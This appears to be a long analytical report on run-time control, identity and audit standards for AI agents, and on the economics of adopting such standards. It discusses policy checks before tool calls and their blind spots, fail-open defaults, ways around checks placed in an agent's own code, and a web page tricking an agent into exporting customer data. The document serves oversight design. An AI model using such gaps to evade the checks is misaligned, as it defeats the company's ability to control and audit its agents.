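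The best evidence that the standard can work across products is a proposed addition to the project's code, *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026). The adapters connect Claude Code, Cursor and NVIDIA's agent toolkit to one example guardian through configuration alone. They are needed because the products block actions differently. Claude Code expects a decision in a particular field of its hook's reply, Cursor uses a permission field and an exit code, and the NVIDIA adapter raises an error inside the program. In tests with the real Claude Code program, harmless commands ran and forbidden ones did not.

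This comes close to what a standard autonomy layer would have to do, because one guardian can apply the same rule to competing agents. But it is only a demonstration by people working on the standard, and the three products do not include Codex. Agent Control Standard's roadmap also defers native support for deny and modify in MCP and A2A to a third major version.

### Judging an action by what came before it

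Errico, an independent researcher, wrote *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (February 2026) to define what a product must do before its seller can claim to control agents at run time. In an example much like the email assistant, a user asks an agent for a summary of third-quarter sales for the leadership team. The agent queries the customer database and then tries to email an outside partner. The company permits database queries and emails, but the two together may leak customer data.

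An AARM system therefore judges each action together with the session so far. The paper defines the context after action *n* as:

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

Here aₙ is the action, oₙ is its output, and δₙ contains facts derived from them, such as the sensitivity of the data. A policy takes the proposed action and the accumulated context and returns one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, step up (ask a person) or defer.

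Some actions, such as deleting a production database, are forbidden whatever the context. For others, context can reverse the usual decision. An agent that is normally allowed to email outsiders may be blocked from doing so after it has read customer records, and one that is normally forbidden to delete records may be allowed to when a user asks it to clean up that user's own test data. If the system can't determine whether to allow an action, such as when an agent changes passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance period, it defers the action until it has more information. If the deferral times out, the system denies the action.

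Errico also recommends, but does not require, a measure of how far an agent has drifted from the original request:

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cos(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

The function `embed` turns the request r₀ and the action aₙ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. When the meanings are similar, the cosine is close to 1, so the distance is close to 0. In the paper's example, the email to the outside partner has a distance of 0.72. Errico leaves each company to calibrate its own threshold. The measure may help to spot an agent that has started unrelated work, but sending the right report to the wrong Dana would probably score almost the same as sending it to the right one.

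The paper describes four places for the check: a gateway between the agent and its tools, the agent's own code, the operating system, and the vendor's service. A check in the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but it detects low-level events such as a network connection, which don't show that the agent is emailing a report. Errico therefore does not count a check at that level as compliant by itself. With a hosted product such as ChatGPT, the customer controls neither the code nor the machine, so the vendor must provide a hook that waits for the customer's decision before any tool runs.

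AARM does not yet define the messages that such a hook would exchange, so two products could meet all its requirements and still need an adapter to use the same policy service.

### Where the three proposals agree and conflict

| | Microsoft's specification | Agent Control Standard | AARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it supplies | Manifest format, input format, verdicts and a working engine | Hooks, message format, tracing and inventory | Requirements for a compliant product |
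| Verdicts | Allow, warn, deny, escalate; the toolkit adds transform | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, deny, modify, step up, defer |
| Session history | The host keeps it and sends it with each check | The host supplies earlier turns to the guardian | The AARM system must accumulate it |
| If the check fails | Deny | Proceed and log by default; deny is optional | Deny |
| Maturity | Public preview, version 0.3.1-beta | Version 0.1.0 | Published requirements, with some conforming products (Resilient Cyber) |
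| Agent products | Microsoft Agent Framework; endorsed by CrewAI | Proposed adapters for Claude Code, Cursor and NVIDIA's toolkit | Integration patterns for LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and others |
| Home | Microsoft | OWASP | CSAI Foundation, part of the Cloud Security Alliance |

All three place the decisive check before the action and outside the model, and their rules can depend on earlier events. Most of the verdicts translate easily. "Escalate", "ask" and "step up" all bring in an approver, and a warning is an allowed action with a note attached. "Defer" is harder to translate into Microsoft's terms, because a deferred action may be waiting for more data rather than approval.

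The more serious conflict is over what happens when the policy service fails. Suppose it is down when the assistant tries to email the report. Microsoft's engine and AARM require the email to wait or fail. Under the Agent Control Standard's default, which bar-capsule's adapters follow, the email goes out and the adapter logs that no decision arrived. A company can change that setting, and later work on the Claude Code adapter blocks tool calls by default. But the same written rule can still have opposite effects in an outage, so a portable rule has to specify what happens when the service is unavailable.

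AARM is not entirely consistent about whether an agent may bypass the policy check. Its core requirements forbid any mode that does so, but its description of checks in the agent's own code allows a company to let the agent proceed when a check fails, though it recommends against this.

If agents' actions are blocked whenever the policy service fails, one fault can stop every agent that depends on it. Letting the actions proceed keeps the agents working but removes the limit at a time when the company may not be watching. That may be sensible when an agent is reading a public web page, but it is hard to defend when the agent is sending an email containing confidential data.

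The three projects appear to have remained separate. Vanta, a compliance company, donated AARM to the CSAI Foundation in April 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author helps lead the project. The Agent Control Standard went to OWASP, while Microsoft's toolkit now contains its own version of the Agent Control Specification. Forkast, a news site, found no formal coordination between OWASP's work on the standard and agent projects at the US standards agency NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation. The standard and the specification also share initials, so "ACS support" in a product's advertising could refer to either.

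### Autonomy levels as settings

Feng and colleagues propose five autonomy levels that describe the user's role, from operator to observer. None of the three proposals uses these levels as standard settings, but a company could build them from the verdicts. In Microsoft's format, the host could add a field such as `autonomy_level` to the snapshot, and a rule for the mail tool could read it.

For an email to a colleague, the rule would return `allow` if the worker is an observer, `escalate` if the worker is an approver, and `deny` if the worker is an operator who wants help only with wording. A separate rule could deny emails to outsiders at every level, so giving the assistant more independence would not let it email them. The company could also set levels by tool, letting the assistant search files alone but requiring approval to send mail.

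The collaborator and consultant levels are harder to express as rules. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent, while a consultant advises an agent that takes the lead. A user in either role might approve the same email, so the verdict for the mail tool would be the same. The levels differ in the conversation before the tool call, which the harness or the product's design has to provide. Rules can limit what an agent does alone, but they can't make it consult the user well.

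The rules must also specify who counts as an approver. AARM's "step up" requires a human, while Microsoft's `escalate` refers only to an approval service. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another agent, so two companies could both select "approver" and have very different amounts of human oversight.

An agent's autonomy level can change during a session. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Microsoft products that grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's risk rises. A similar rule could move the email assistant from the observer level to the approver level after it opens a confidential file. This seems more useful than one level for the whole agent, provided that the risk score is reliable.

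Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body would evaluate an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and setting. A company's policy engine could then block the agent from running above that level. Buyers could all refer to the same certificate instead of each repeating the evaluation.

Certification is weak because agents change too easily. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default autonomy in August 2026 without retraining the model, and a company can add a powerful tool in minutes. A certificate would need to cover the harness's configuration as well as the model, and lapse after any important change. The company would also need proof of identity showing that the running agent is the certified one.

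An autonomy level also doesn't indicate how much damage an agent could do. An unsupervised agent with a calculator and one that can make payments could both have an observer certificate. Certificates therefore look more practical for narrow, stable products, such as an assistant that files expense claims with a fixed set of tools, than for general agents. Even for those products, a certificate would be more informative if it listed the permitted tools and the largest payment allowed alongside the level.

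### What a check cannot see

A policy engine can apply rules only to the information it receives. If the host doesn't record that a file is confidential, the engine can't apply a rule about confidential files to it. AARM requires systems to treat unclassified data as having the highest sensitivity, and to defer an action if the rule governing it depends on a missing fact. Under these requirements, agents at a company with poorly labelled files would stop constantly.

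Reading the proposed message may not supply the missing fact either, because an email can look ordinary even when its recipient has no right to the information. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* compares checks on visible content with Sentinel, a check that consults facts about the organisation. For the sales report, this could mean looking up whether Dana still works in finance. The rule then depends on the staff directory being correct.

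Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Accumulated context helps when someone has anticipated the combination, such as reading customer records and then emailing an outsider. It helps less when the model has summarised or paraphrased the data, because the email may share no text with the original file. Errico lists tracking data through a model as an open problem. PCAS's graph can show that the model read a file before it sent an email, but it may still be unclear whether a particular sentence in the email draws on that file.

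Checks that consider more context also take longer. Errico estimates that a simple fixed rule can run in under a millisecond, while the distance calculation may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, checks on 1,000 actions would add 100 seconds to a session. Sending more of the doubtful cases to people also has a drawback, since users who approve nearly everything provide little protection.

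When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's policy engine has even less information, because it receives the second agent's tool calls only if that agent's host shares them. Errico considers keeping permissions and records consistent across such chains an unsolved problem.

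## Identity, delegated authority and records of what agents did

Suppose the document agent that makes the sales PDF belongs to another company. It has to fetch the spreadsheet from the worker's file store, and it uses its own helper agent to draw the charts. Three agents are now acting on one person's request. Before the file store responds to any of them, it must check who is making the request, on whose behalf, with what permission, and whether that permission is still valid.

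### The worker's access token

Many online services handle this with OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The worker signs in at the company's login service and allows the assistant to read files and send mail. The login service then issues an access token, a piece of data that the assistant attaches to each request. A token typically has a list of permitted actions (its scope), an intended service (its audience) and an expiry time.

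*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency NIST, reports that it has quickly become common for users to share their passwords with agents. The agent can then do whatever the user can do, and a file store can't distinguish between them. Developers also give agents long-lived keys, which tend to end up unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds them can use them. Anyone who obtains an ordinary OAuth token can likewise use it until it expires, but an add-on called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the sender to prove that it holds a matching secret.

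Even a proper token can hide the fact that an agent acted. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), from a security blog, gives the example of an agent that uses its owner's token to reach a customer database. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list at 2 a.m., the log shows an employee running an ordinary export.

An OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another has offered a remedy since January 2020. The new token can name both the person who delegated the task (`sub`) and the program acting for that person (`act`). The file store can then log that the assistant read the file on the worker's behalf. Darinor believes most agent products don't use this, but gives no count.

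### Which agent the name refers to

The `act` field needs an identifier, but engineers have not agreed on what it should identify. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on the autumn meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth. Participants discussed how OAuth has not clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it.

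The document agent's vendor may run thousands of copies for different customers. The company needs an identifier for each copy, so that it can block only the one an attacker has taken over, and an identifier for the software, so that it can block every copy if the vendor releases a faulty version. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company, told NIST that an agent's identity should also be tied to an owning organisation, so that someone is accountable for what the agent does.

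None of these identifiers establishes that the document agent may read the spreadsheet. Conversely, Flanagan points out that a service can confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. The chart helper needs proof that it may read some figures, but it does not need the worker's name.

### How permission should narrow

At each hand-over, the receiving agent should get only the permission its part of the job requires. For the sales report, the chain might look like this:

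| Who is acting | For whom | Permission | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | The worker | Read the sales folder and send mail to colleagues | 60 minutes |
| Document agent | The worker, through the assistant | Read one spreadsheet | 10 minutes |
| Chart helper | The worker, through both agents | Read one sheet of that spreadsheet | 2 minutes |

If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the sets of actions that the three agents may take, the rule is:

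P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

Each set is a subset of the one before it, and P₁ is a subset of what the worker may do. Each token should also expire no later than the token it came from.

Traditional OAuth scopes are often too coarse for this. A scope such as `files.read` may open every file the worker can read. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for a particular action on a particular item. With that extension and token exchange, the document agent's token could contain:

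```json
{
  "sub": "worker@company.example",
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "exp": 1796472600,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "file_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "file_380"
  }],
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-agent.vendor.example",
    "act": { "sub": "email-assistant.company.example" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed the job on. A third agent would add another nested `act`.

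OAuth can therefore describe a chain but does much less to control one. Under the token exchange standard, the file store must base its decision on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. The standard has no rule for refusing a chain that is too long or that passed through a banned supplier, and it doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The login service has to enforce that, and it has to recognise an agent that belongs to another company.

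A draft standard called Transaction Tokens would carry the details of a permission along a chain of calls and help ensure that the permission narrows along the way. The draft is designed for services inside one trusted domain, so it helps if the company runs all three agents but not if an outside provider runs the document agent. WorkOS, which sells login software, advises customers who depend on deep chains of agents to "expect to pioneer", and notes that NIST also treats such chains as an open question.

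Even a narrowly scoped token doesn't control what an agent does with the file it is allowed to read, so the company still needs to check each action at run time.

### Taking permission back

Suppose the worker cancels the job after realising that the spreadsheet contains salaries. The login service can revoke the assistant's token, but a file store that checks tokens without contacting the login service will keep accepting it until it expires. The document agent's token may also keep working, because the token exchange standard lets implementers decide whether revoking one token cancels those derived from it.

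Short expiry times are the simplest protection. In the table above, the document agent could keep fetching the file for at most ten minutes after the worker cancelled. NIST observes that companies commonly deploy short-lived agents but do not always realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

No token system can recall a spreadsheet that the document agent has already downloaded. The company would have to ask the vendor to delete it, and would need a contract requiring the vendor to comply.

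### How far NIST has got

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The center asked companies how they identify agents, what information an agent's identity should include, and which existing standards might need to change. Galluzzo, one of NIST's identity specialists, said in the talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

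The August blog post, which drew on those responses, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. Tokens should be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only for the intended service. NIST also warns against relying heavily on human approval. It generally considers existing identity standards a sound base for agents and thinks companies' main failing is not using them.

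The post promised a sequel on the principles a durable agent identity system needs. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three colleagues (2026), followed on 27 October. The tenets are part of a blog series and not a formal standard, so a buyer can use them to question a supplier but can't ask for proof of conformity.

The practical project has moved slowly. In mid-November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for super intelligence), still listed its status as soliciting comments. The centre had released a summary of the responses but not yet a draft project description. The working demonstration that NIST plans, which vendors could copy, is therefore some way off.

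The demonstration may not cover the document agent anyway. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the project focuses on agents inside an organisation and may address external agents from untrusted sources later. A contracted supplier's agent might fall within its scope, but one the assistant found in a public directory probably wouldn't.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that AI agents need detailed answers from identity systems that are "still maturing". In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa says that the US government has no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity.

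### What a useful record contains

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes an invented case whose elements are all common. A company runs a purchasing agent on an existing shared account with broad permissions. Two weeks after launch, auditors find that the agent has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The company has chat transcripts, prompt fragments and tool logs, but none of them alone explains what happened.

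A better record would connect those fragments. For the sales report, it would show the worker's request, the agent and running copy that acted, the permission it held, the exact call to the mail tool, the rule that applied, the verdict, any human approval and the result. Two industry coalitions asked NIST for much of this in comments that Kotz summarises, including a clear separation between what the person intended and what the agent did. If the report went to the wrong Dana, the mail tool's log alone can't show whether the worker typed that address or asked for Dana in finance and the agent chose the wrong one.

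The record also has to resist later editing. One common method gives every entry a fingerprint calculated from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes. Altering an old entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else.

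Detailed records reduce privacy. Flanagan contrasts a log of someone's visits to airline sites with the instruction that person might give an agent: find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price and allows a job interview without the current employer finding out. If every service in the chain receives the same identifier for that person, the services can combine their information about them. The example token above has this flaw because it carries the worker's email address through another company's agent. The login service could replace the address with a random identifier that only the file store can match to the worker, so that the company would still have a full record but its suppliers would not.

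### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

OpenTelemetry is the main candidate for a shared record format. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, linked to the operation that started it. An agent's run could be one span, with a span inside it for each model call and tool call. An engineer can read the spans as a tree and find the step that failed.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* sets common names for the operations of models and agents, and for MCP. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added MCP, and 1.41 split calls to agents into "client" and "internal" forms. This split should help separate a request to an outside document agent from work inside the company's own program.

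The conventions were not stable in mid-2026. Greptime found them still marked "Development" in May, and TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, gives the same status for the separate project that now maintains them. Field names can therefore change, as when version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A security team that searches only for the old name will miss newer records.

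OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises software built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old names by default and to offer the new ones as an option. This protects existing dashboards, but two products can then both support OpenTelemetry and label the same event differently.

### Forrester's three gaps

Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) explains why companies struggle to govern agents from several vendors in one place. Forrester, a consultancy, was preparing a report on this market in spring 2026. In its February poll of 47 technology vendors, 79% recognised software for controlling agents as a distinct product category, which is weak evidence of demand because many vendors hope to sell it. The paper also refers to a "version 2.1" of MCP, although MCP names its versions by date. The three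 gaps the paper identifies are still a useful checklist, though each has changed since.

**Telemetry.** Forrester objected that OpenTelemetry's AI conventions were experimental and recorded operations without identifying the agent or the business policy that applied to it. Later versions record more operations, and the Agent Control Standard has since added tracing of an agent's decisions. This gap has narrowed the most, but that standard is at an early stage and the underlying conventions were still in development, so a company that builds on these formats now should expect to revise its work.

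Forrester considered portable identity the most important gap. It wants one standard description that follows an agent from development into use and lists its model, tools, permissions, spending limit and behavioural constraints. NIST's work has not yet produced one, and the engineers at the autumn meeting were still discussing what an identifier should refer to. Forrester may also be putting too much in one document, since an agent's tools can change in minutes while its owner may stay the same for years. A stable identifier that points to a separate, dated configuration record would probably work better, because an agent could gain a tool and keep the same identifier.

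**Passing on policy changes.** Suppose the company decides that the assistant now needs approval for every email. Forrester found no standard message that would carry this change to every vendor's platform, and none that would let a platform report that an agent had strayed from its expected behaviour. Microsoft's specification and the Agent Control Standard, which both appeared after Forrester's article, offer a partial answer. If every agent consults one policy service, the company can change the rule there and the next check will apply it. NIST mentions AuthZEN, an existing standard for consulting an outside policy service. A shared policy service can change what an agent may do next, but it doesn't provide a standard command to suspend an agent mid-job, and it reaches the document agent only if the vendor agrees to consult the company's service.

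### Five protocols and six tests of governance

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) measured how much control the protocols themselves provide. It checked the specifications of five protocols, as of June 2026, for six functions: group membership, structured deliberation, voting, preservation of minority views, escalation to a human, and an audit trail that can't be altered unnoticed. Each function scored two points for full support and one for partial support, for a maximum of 12 per protocol.

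| Protocol | Main purpose | Score | Partial support for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | 1 | Audit |
| A2A | Handing over tasks | 1 | Membership |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Negotiation between agents | 2 | Membership, deliberation |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages | 0 | None |
| ERC-8004 | Identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain | 2 | Membership, audit |

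No protocol fully supported any function, and none of the five had human escalation, voting or a way to preserve dissent.

The low totals overstate the protocols' shortcomings, because the six functions suit groups of agents that debate and vote. The functions come partly from parliamentary procedure and theories of collective decision-making. In the paper's example, five agents cast sealed votes on whether a system design meets compliance rules, and the question goes to a vice-president if their average confidence falls below 0.6. The email assistant needs none of the voting features. A protocol for reaching a mail server loses eight of the 12 points for lacking features that few people would expect it to have.

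Escalation and audit also matter to a single agent. On those two functions, MCP and ERC-8004 each score 1 out of 4, and the other three protocols score 0. These scores are still poor, though less striking than the broader result.

The score for escalation also depends on a strict definition. MCP lets a server pause and ask the user for input. Kang and Diponegoro discuss this feature but give no credit for it, because the protocol doesn't specify which decisions must go to a person or at what level of risk. A2A's input-required state can also pause a task, but A2A doesn't specify when an agent must ask either. A more generous scorer might give both protocols partial credit, which would raise MCP to 2 out of 4 and A2A to 1.

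The paper scored the November 2025 version of MCP. The July 2026 revision would probably score no higher. Servers can still request input, but the revision removed the sessions that counted towards MCP's partial credit for audit and marked MCP's own logging for removal.

A function missing from a protocol may still exist in the products around it. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge this, noting that Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, has its own access rules and audit log. The run-time control projects can also send an action to an approver. Those controls may be enough inside one company, but they don't carry over when the assistant hands its work to another company's document agent. A2A has an optional extension that gives both companies a common identifier for tracing the job, but the protocol has no standard way to tell the document agent that a person must approve before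 the PDF goes to anyone else.

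## Why companies adopt a common standard, and when they hold back

Most agent products can now use the same tool servers, but a company that sets rules on what agents may do still has to adapt those rules for each product. Economists have studied this kind of uneven adoption since the 1980s. Their work suggests asking who gains when one more company adopts a standard, and whether those who gain also pay for the adoption.

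### Network benefits and inertia

Some products become more useful as more people use them. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish direct benefits from indirect ones. Telephone owners benefit directly when more people get telephones, while computer owners benefit indirectly because software makers write more programs for popular machines. A tool protocol's benefits are mostly indirect. The office worker with the email assistant gains nothing immediately when a stranger starts using MCP, but each new user gives mail companies another reason to maintain an MCP server.

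In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to the product's worth on its own plus an amount that depends on how many users the buyer expects it to have. Buyers must choose before they know how many others will join, so the same products and costs can lead to different outcomes. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and the seller does dominate. Economists call this kind of shift to one product or standard "tipping". A list of partners endorsing a new standard can therefore help it before any of them ships a product, by changing what other companies expect.

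Markets can also stay with an old standard even if everyone would be better off with a new one. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows that when a switch has to be gradual, the first users to move bear more than their share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. Each user may then wait for the others. Engineers defined IPv6, the replacement for the Internet's addressing system, in 1996, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a history of rival network standards, it carried about 1% of global traffic in 2013. MCP has a milder version of this problem, since most servers whose version is visible still respond only to the old handshake.

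Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia." They also find that a market can switch too readily, because companies that move to a new standard may ignore the harm to users left on the old one.

### A model of the threshold

Suppose a vendor of agents adopts a standard when

v + e·x > c

A vendor's benefit from adopting the standard is v if nobody else adopts it and v + e if everyone else does. If adoption costs c, the vendor adopts once x, the share of other vendors that have adopted, exceeds (c − v)/e.

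These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for agents. If v = 1 and c = 4, the threshold is 3/10, or 30%, when e = 10, and 3/4, or 75%, when e = 4.

A vendor that adopts alone loses 3, whether e is 10 or 4. If every vendor adopts, each gains 7 when e = 10 and 1 when e = 4. But if the vendors are identical and decide separately, none of them will go first, even though all would gain from the standard.

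Real vendors differ in how much they gain from adopting a standard, and those with the most to gain can start a chain of adoption. In the next example, the cost is still 4, but the standalone benefit varies between groups of vendors. Each group decides after seeing how many vendors have already adopted.

| Share of vendors | Standalone benefit | Total benefit when e = 10 | Total benefit when e = 4 |
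|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 5 + 0 = 5, adopts | 5 + 0 = 5, adopts |
| 20% | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5, adopts | 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, holds back |
| 20% | 2 | 2 + 4 = 6, adopts | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, holds back |
| 40% | 1 | 1 + 6 = 7, adopts | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, holds back |

The same enthusiasts start both chains, but one ends with every vendor on the standard and the other stops at 20%. Early adopters are therefore weak evidence that a standard will be widely adopted, because one that later stalls can attract them too.

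### Why tool access came before run-time limits

For tool access, e is probably large. When a rival adopts MCP, more tool makers build servers, and those servers also work in the first vendor's product. The standalone benefit is also immediate, since one client and one server are enough to send an email.

A vendor may have little reason to adopt a common standard for run-time limits. It has to build interception points into its harness in a common format, keep that format stable through every redesign, and handle complaints from customers whose policy service is slow. The main benefit, writing a rule once for several products, goes to the customer's security team. The vendor gains little when its rivals expose the same points, and it may lose customers who can now take their rules elsewhere. In the model, with v = 1 and c = 4, the threshold passes 100% once e falls below 3, so the vendor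 won't adopt the standard even if every other vendor does.

Vendors do have some reason to offer controls. Many coding agents already have hooks, presumably because customers want them. But vendors have only a weak incentive to make their hooks work like those of other vendors.

Katz and Shapiro explain why vendors can reject a standard whose total benefits exceed its cost. Suppose a common control format would cost the vendors 2 in total, raise their joint profits by 1 before that cost, and save their customers 4. The total benefit would be 5, but the vendors would lose 1. They would adopt the format only if they could collect enough of the customers' savings to cover that loss, for example through higher prices.

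Internet security has had a related problem. *Network externalities and the deployment of security features and protocols* (2008) notes that early adopters' benefits can fall well below the cost of adoption, which makes it hard for a security technology to spread. The comparison with agents holds only partly, because some Internet security protocols protect little until other networks use them, while a policy engine can, from the first day, block a company's own agent from sending a report. The customer's benefit from adopting alone is often high, but the vendor's is low, and the vendor decides whether to provide the interception point.

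MCP is more than a year older than the three control proposals, which probably explains some of the gap in adoption. But OpenAI announced support for MCP within about four months of its launch, even though it came from Anthropic, a direct competitor. Six months after Microsoft announced its control specification, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among its listed partners. This is a small comparison, but the weaker incentive that the model predicts for control standards would explain the difference better than age alone.

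### Vetoes, payments and adapters

Companies that would gain from a common standard may need the cooperation of a company that would not. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while smaller firms tend to favour it. A large firm's customers already have a big network, so compatibility mostly helps its rivals catch up.

Suppose adopting a control standard would cost each of two vendors 1. The smaller vendor would gain 6 in new business, and the larger would lose 1. Together they would gain 5 at a cost of 2, but the larger vendor would end up 2 worse off, so it refuses. If the smaller vendor pays it 3, the larger ends up 1 better off and the smaller 2 better off. The payment could be a licence fee or a contribution to engineering costs.

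The economist Margolis argues that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects in this way, and that other economists have applied the idea too widely. That seems right where a few vendors can bargain, but it is less convincing for thousands of customers who each save a little time on policy writing and have no simple way to pool their money.

A company can sometimes avoid the veto by building an adapter, which makes its product work with another firm's product without that firm's agreement. Katz and Shapiro cite Honeywell, which in the 1960s developed a program that let its computers run software written for IBM machines. The proposed adapters that connect Claude Code and Cursor to one guardian program work similarly. They use hooks that those products already have, so the vendors don't have to adopt the Agent Control Standard first. But each vendor still controls its hooks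 and can change their format or leave out information that a rule needs.

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters of this kind as one of four routes. In the other three, many firms adopt a standard separately, negotiate one in a standards body, or follow a leader. MCP mostly spread by the last route, with Anthropic as the leader. For run-time limits, adapters look like the most realistic route in the near term because they need the least cooperation from large vendors.

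### The hourglass theorem

How much a standard requires also affects who can adopt it. *On the Hourglass Model* (Beck, 2016) studies systems in which every application must use one common layer to reach the resources below it. On the Internet, that layer moves packets of data from one address to another. Email and video run above it, and cables and radio links lie below it. Engineers draw this as an hourglass, with many applications at the top, many implementations at the bottom and the common layer as the narrow waist.

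Beck calls specification S₁ weaker than S₂ if S₁'s guarantees follow logically from those of S₂. The hourglass theorem is then:

implementations(S₁) ⊇ implementations(S₂)

applications(S₁) ⊆ applications(S₂)

Any system that meets the stronger specification, S₂, also meets the weaker one, S₁, so S₁ has at least as many possible implementations. An application that needs only S₁ will also work on a system that meets S₂, so S₂ supports at least as many applications.

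A thin tool protocol specifies that a tool has a name, accepts arguments and returns a result. A stricter standard could also require the host to pause before each call, send a policy engine the arguments and the sensitivity of everything the agent has read, and block the call if no verdict arrives. A harness that keeps no record of which files the agent has read can implement the thin protocol but not the stricter standard. The thin protocol is enough for emailing the sales report, but only the stricter standard can support a guarantee that no email leaves the company after the agent has opened a confidential file.

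*Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) notes that the two sets can sometimes stay the same size when a specification changes, and that other considerations may decide a particular design. The theorem also doesn't always favour the thinnest standard. Beck recommends choosing the applications the layer must support, then looking for the weakest specification that supports them all, and regards the choice of applications as the most consequential step.

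For agents, the result depends on which rules make that list. Blocking email to outsiders requires one check before a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments as input and "allow" or "deny" as output. All three control proposals include this check. A rule about confidential files also requires the host to track what the agent has read and label it in a form the policy engine can process. A small common core that supports the first kind of rule could plausibly spread well before one that also supports the second. The company in the running example could then block all email to outsiders with one rule, but would still need custom work to block only emails containing sales reports.

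Some proposals for a common agent layer don't include checks on what an agent may do. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025), for example, argues for minimal standards that reuse existing infrastructure and consist of messaging between agents, interoperable interactions, state management and discovery.

Beck's closest historical example is the Grid, a project for sharing computing resources. Its common layer required every user and resource to have a certificate from an approved hierarchy of authorities. Beck leaves open how much this hurt adoption but is certain that a layer without the requirement would have had more possible implementations. Leaving security out also has drawbacks. Beck recalls David Clark, one of the Internet's architects, saying he regretted the lack of security in its common layer. Adding it later has been slow, and Ozment and Schechter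 (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, observe that deploying security improvements across the Internet proved harder than many had expected.

### FIPA and the agents of the 1990s

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, aimed to let agents from different developers work together, an aim similar to A2A's. Poslad (2007), *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, gives a participant's account of the resulting standard. Each message named a sender, a receiver and a type of act, such as a request. In Poslad's example, a customer's agent asks a hotelier's agent to book a suite. The standard also defined each type of act in formal logic, in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions.

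FIPA attracted more than 60 members from over 20 countries. Poslad's 2003 survey found 80 projects that reported using it, and developers built between ten and twenty toolkits. In tests in 1999 and 2001, three of those toolkits needed only minor changes for their core functions to work together. FIPA also had a small network effect. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, several developers made their platforms FIPA-compliant to join Agentcities, a test network of agents.

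The FIPA standard never came into general use. Poslad reports that most application developers skipped its formal logic and worked out what a message meant from its place in an agreed sequence. Compliance with the logic was hard to test, and the logic bound only the sender, so a receiver could ignore a request's intended effect and still comply. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, blame the lack of adoption on FIPA's complexity and its poor fit with the web, where servers usually handle each request independently. They add that even when Agentcities agents followed the standard, they needed further private agreements before they could work together.

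The hourglass theorem fits part of this history, since FIPA's specification was strong and few developers implemented all of it. But according to Petrova and colleagues, the main bottleneck was the agents themselves, which couldn't reason well enough to do the valuable work that would have justified a complex standard. In the adoption model, both v and e were low, so a thinner FIPA might have failed too.

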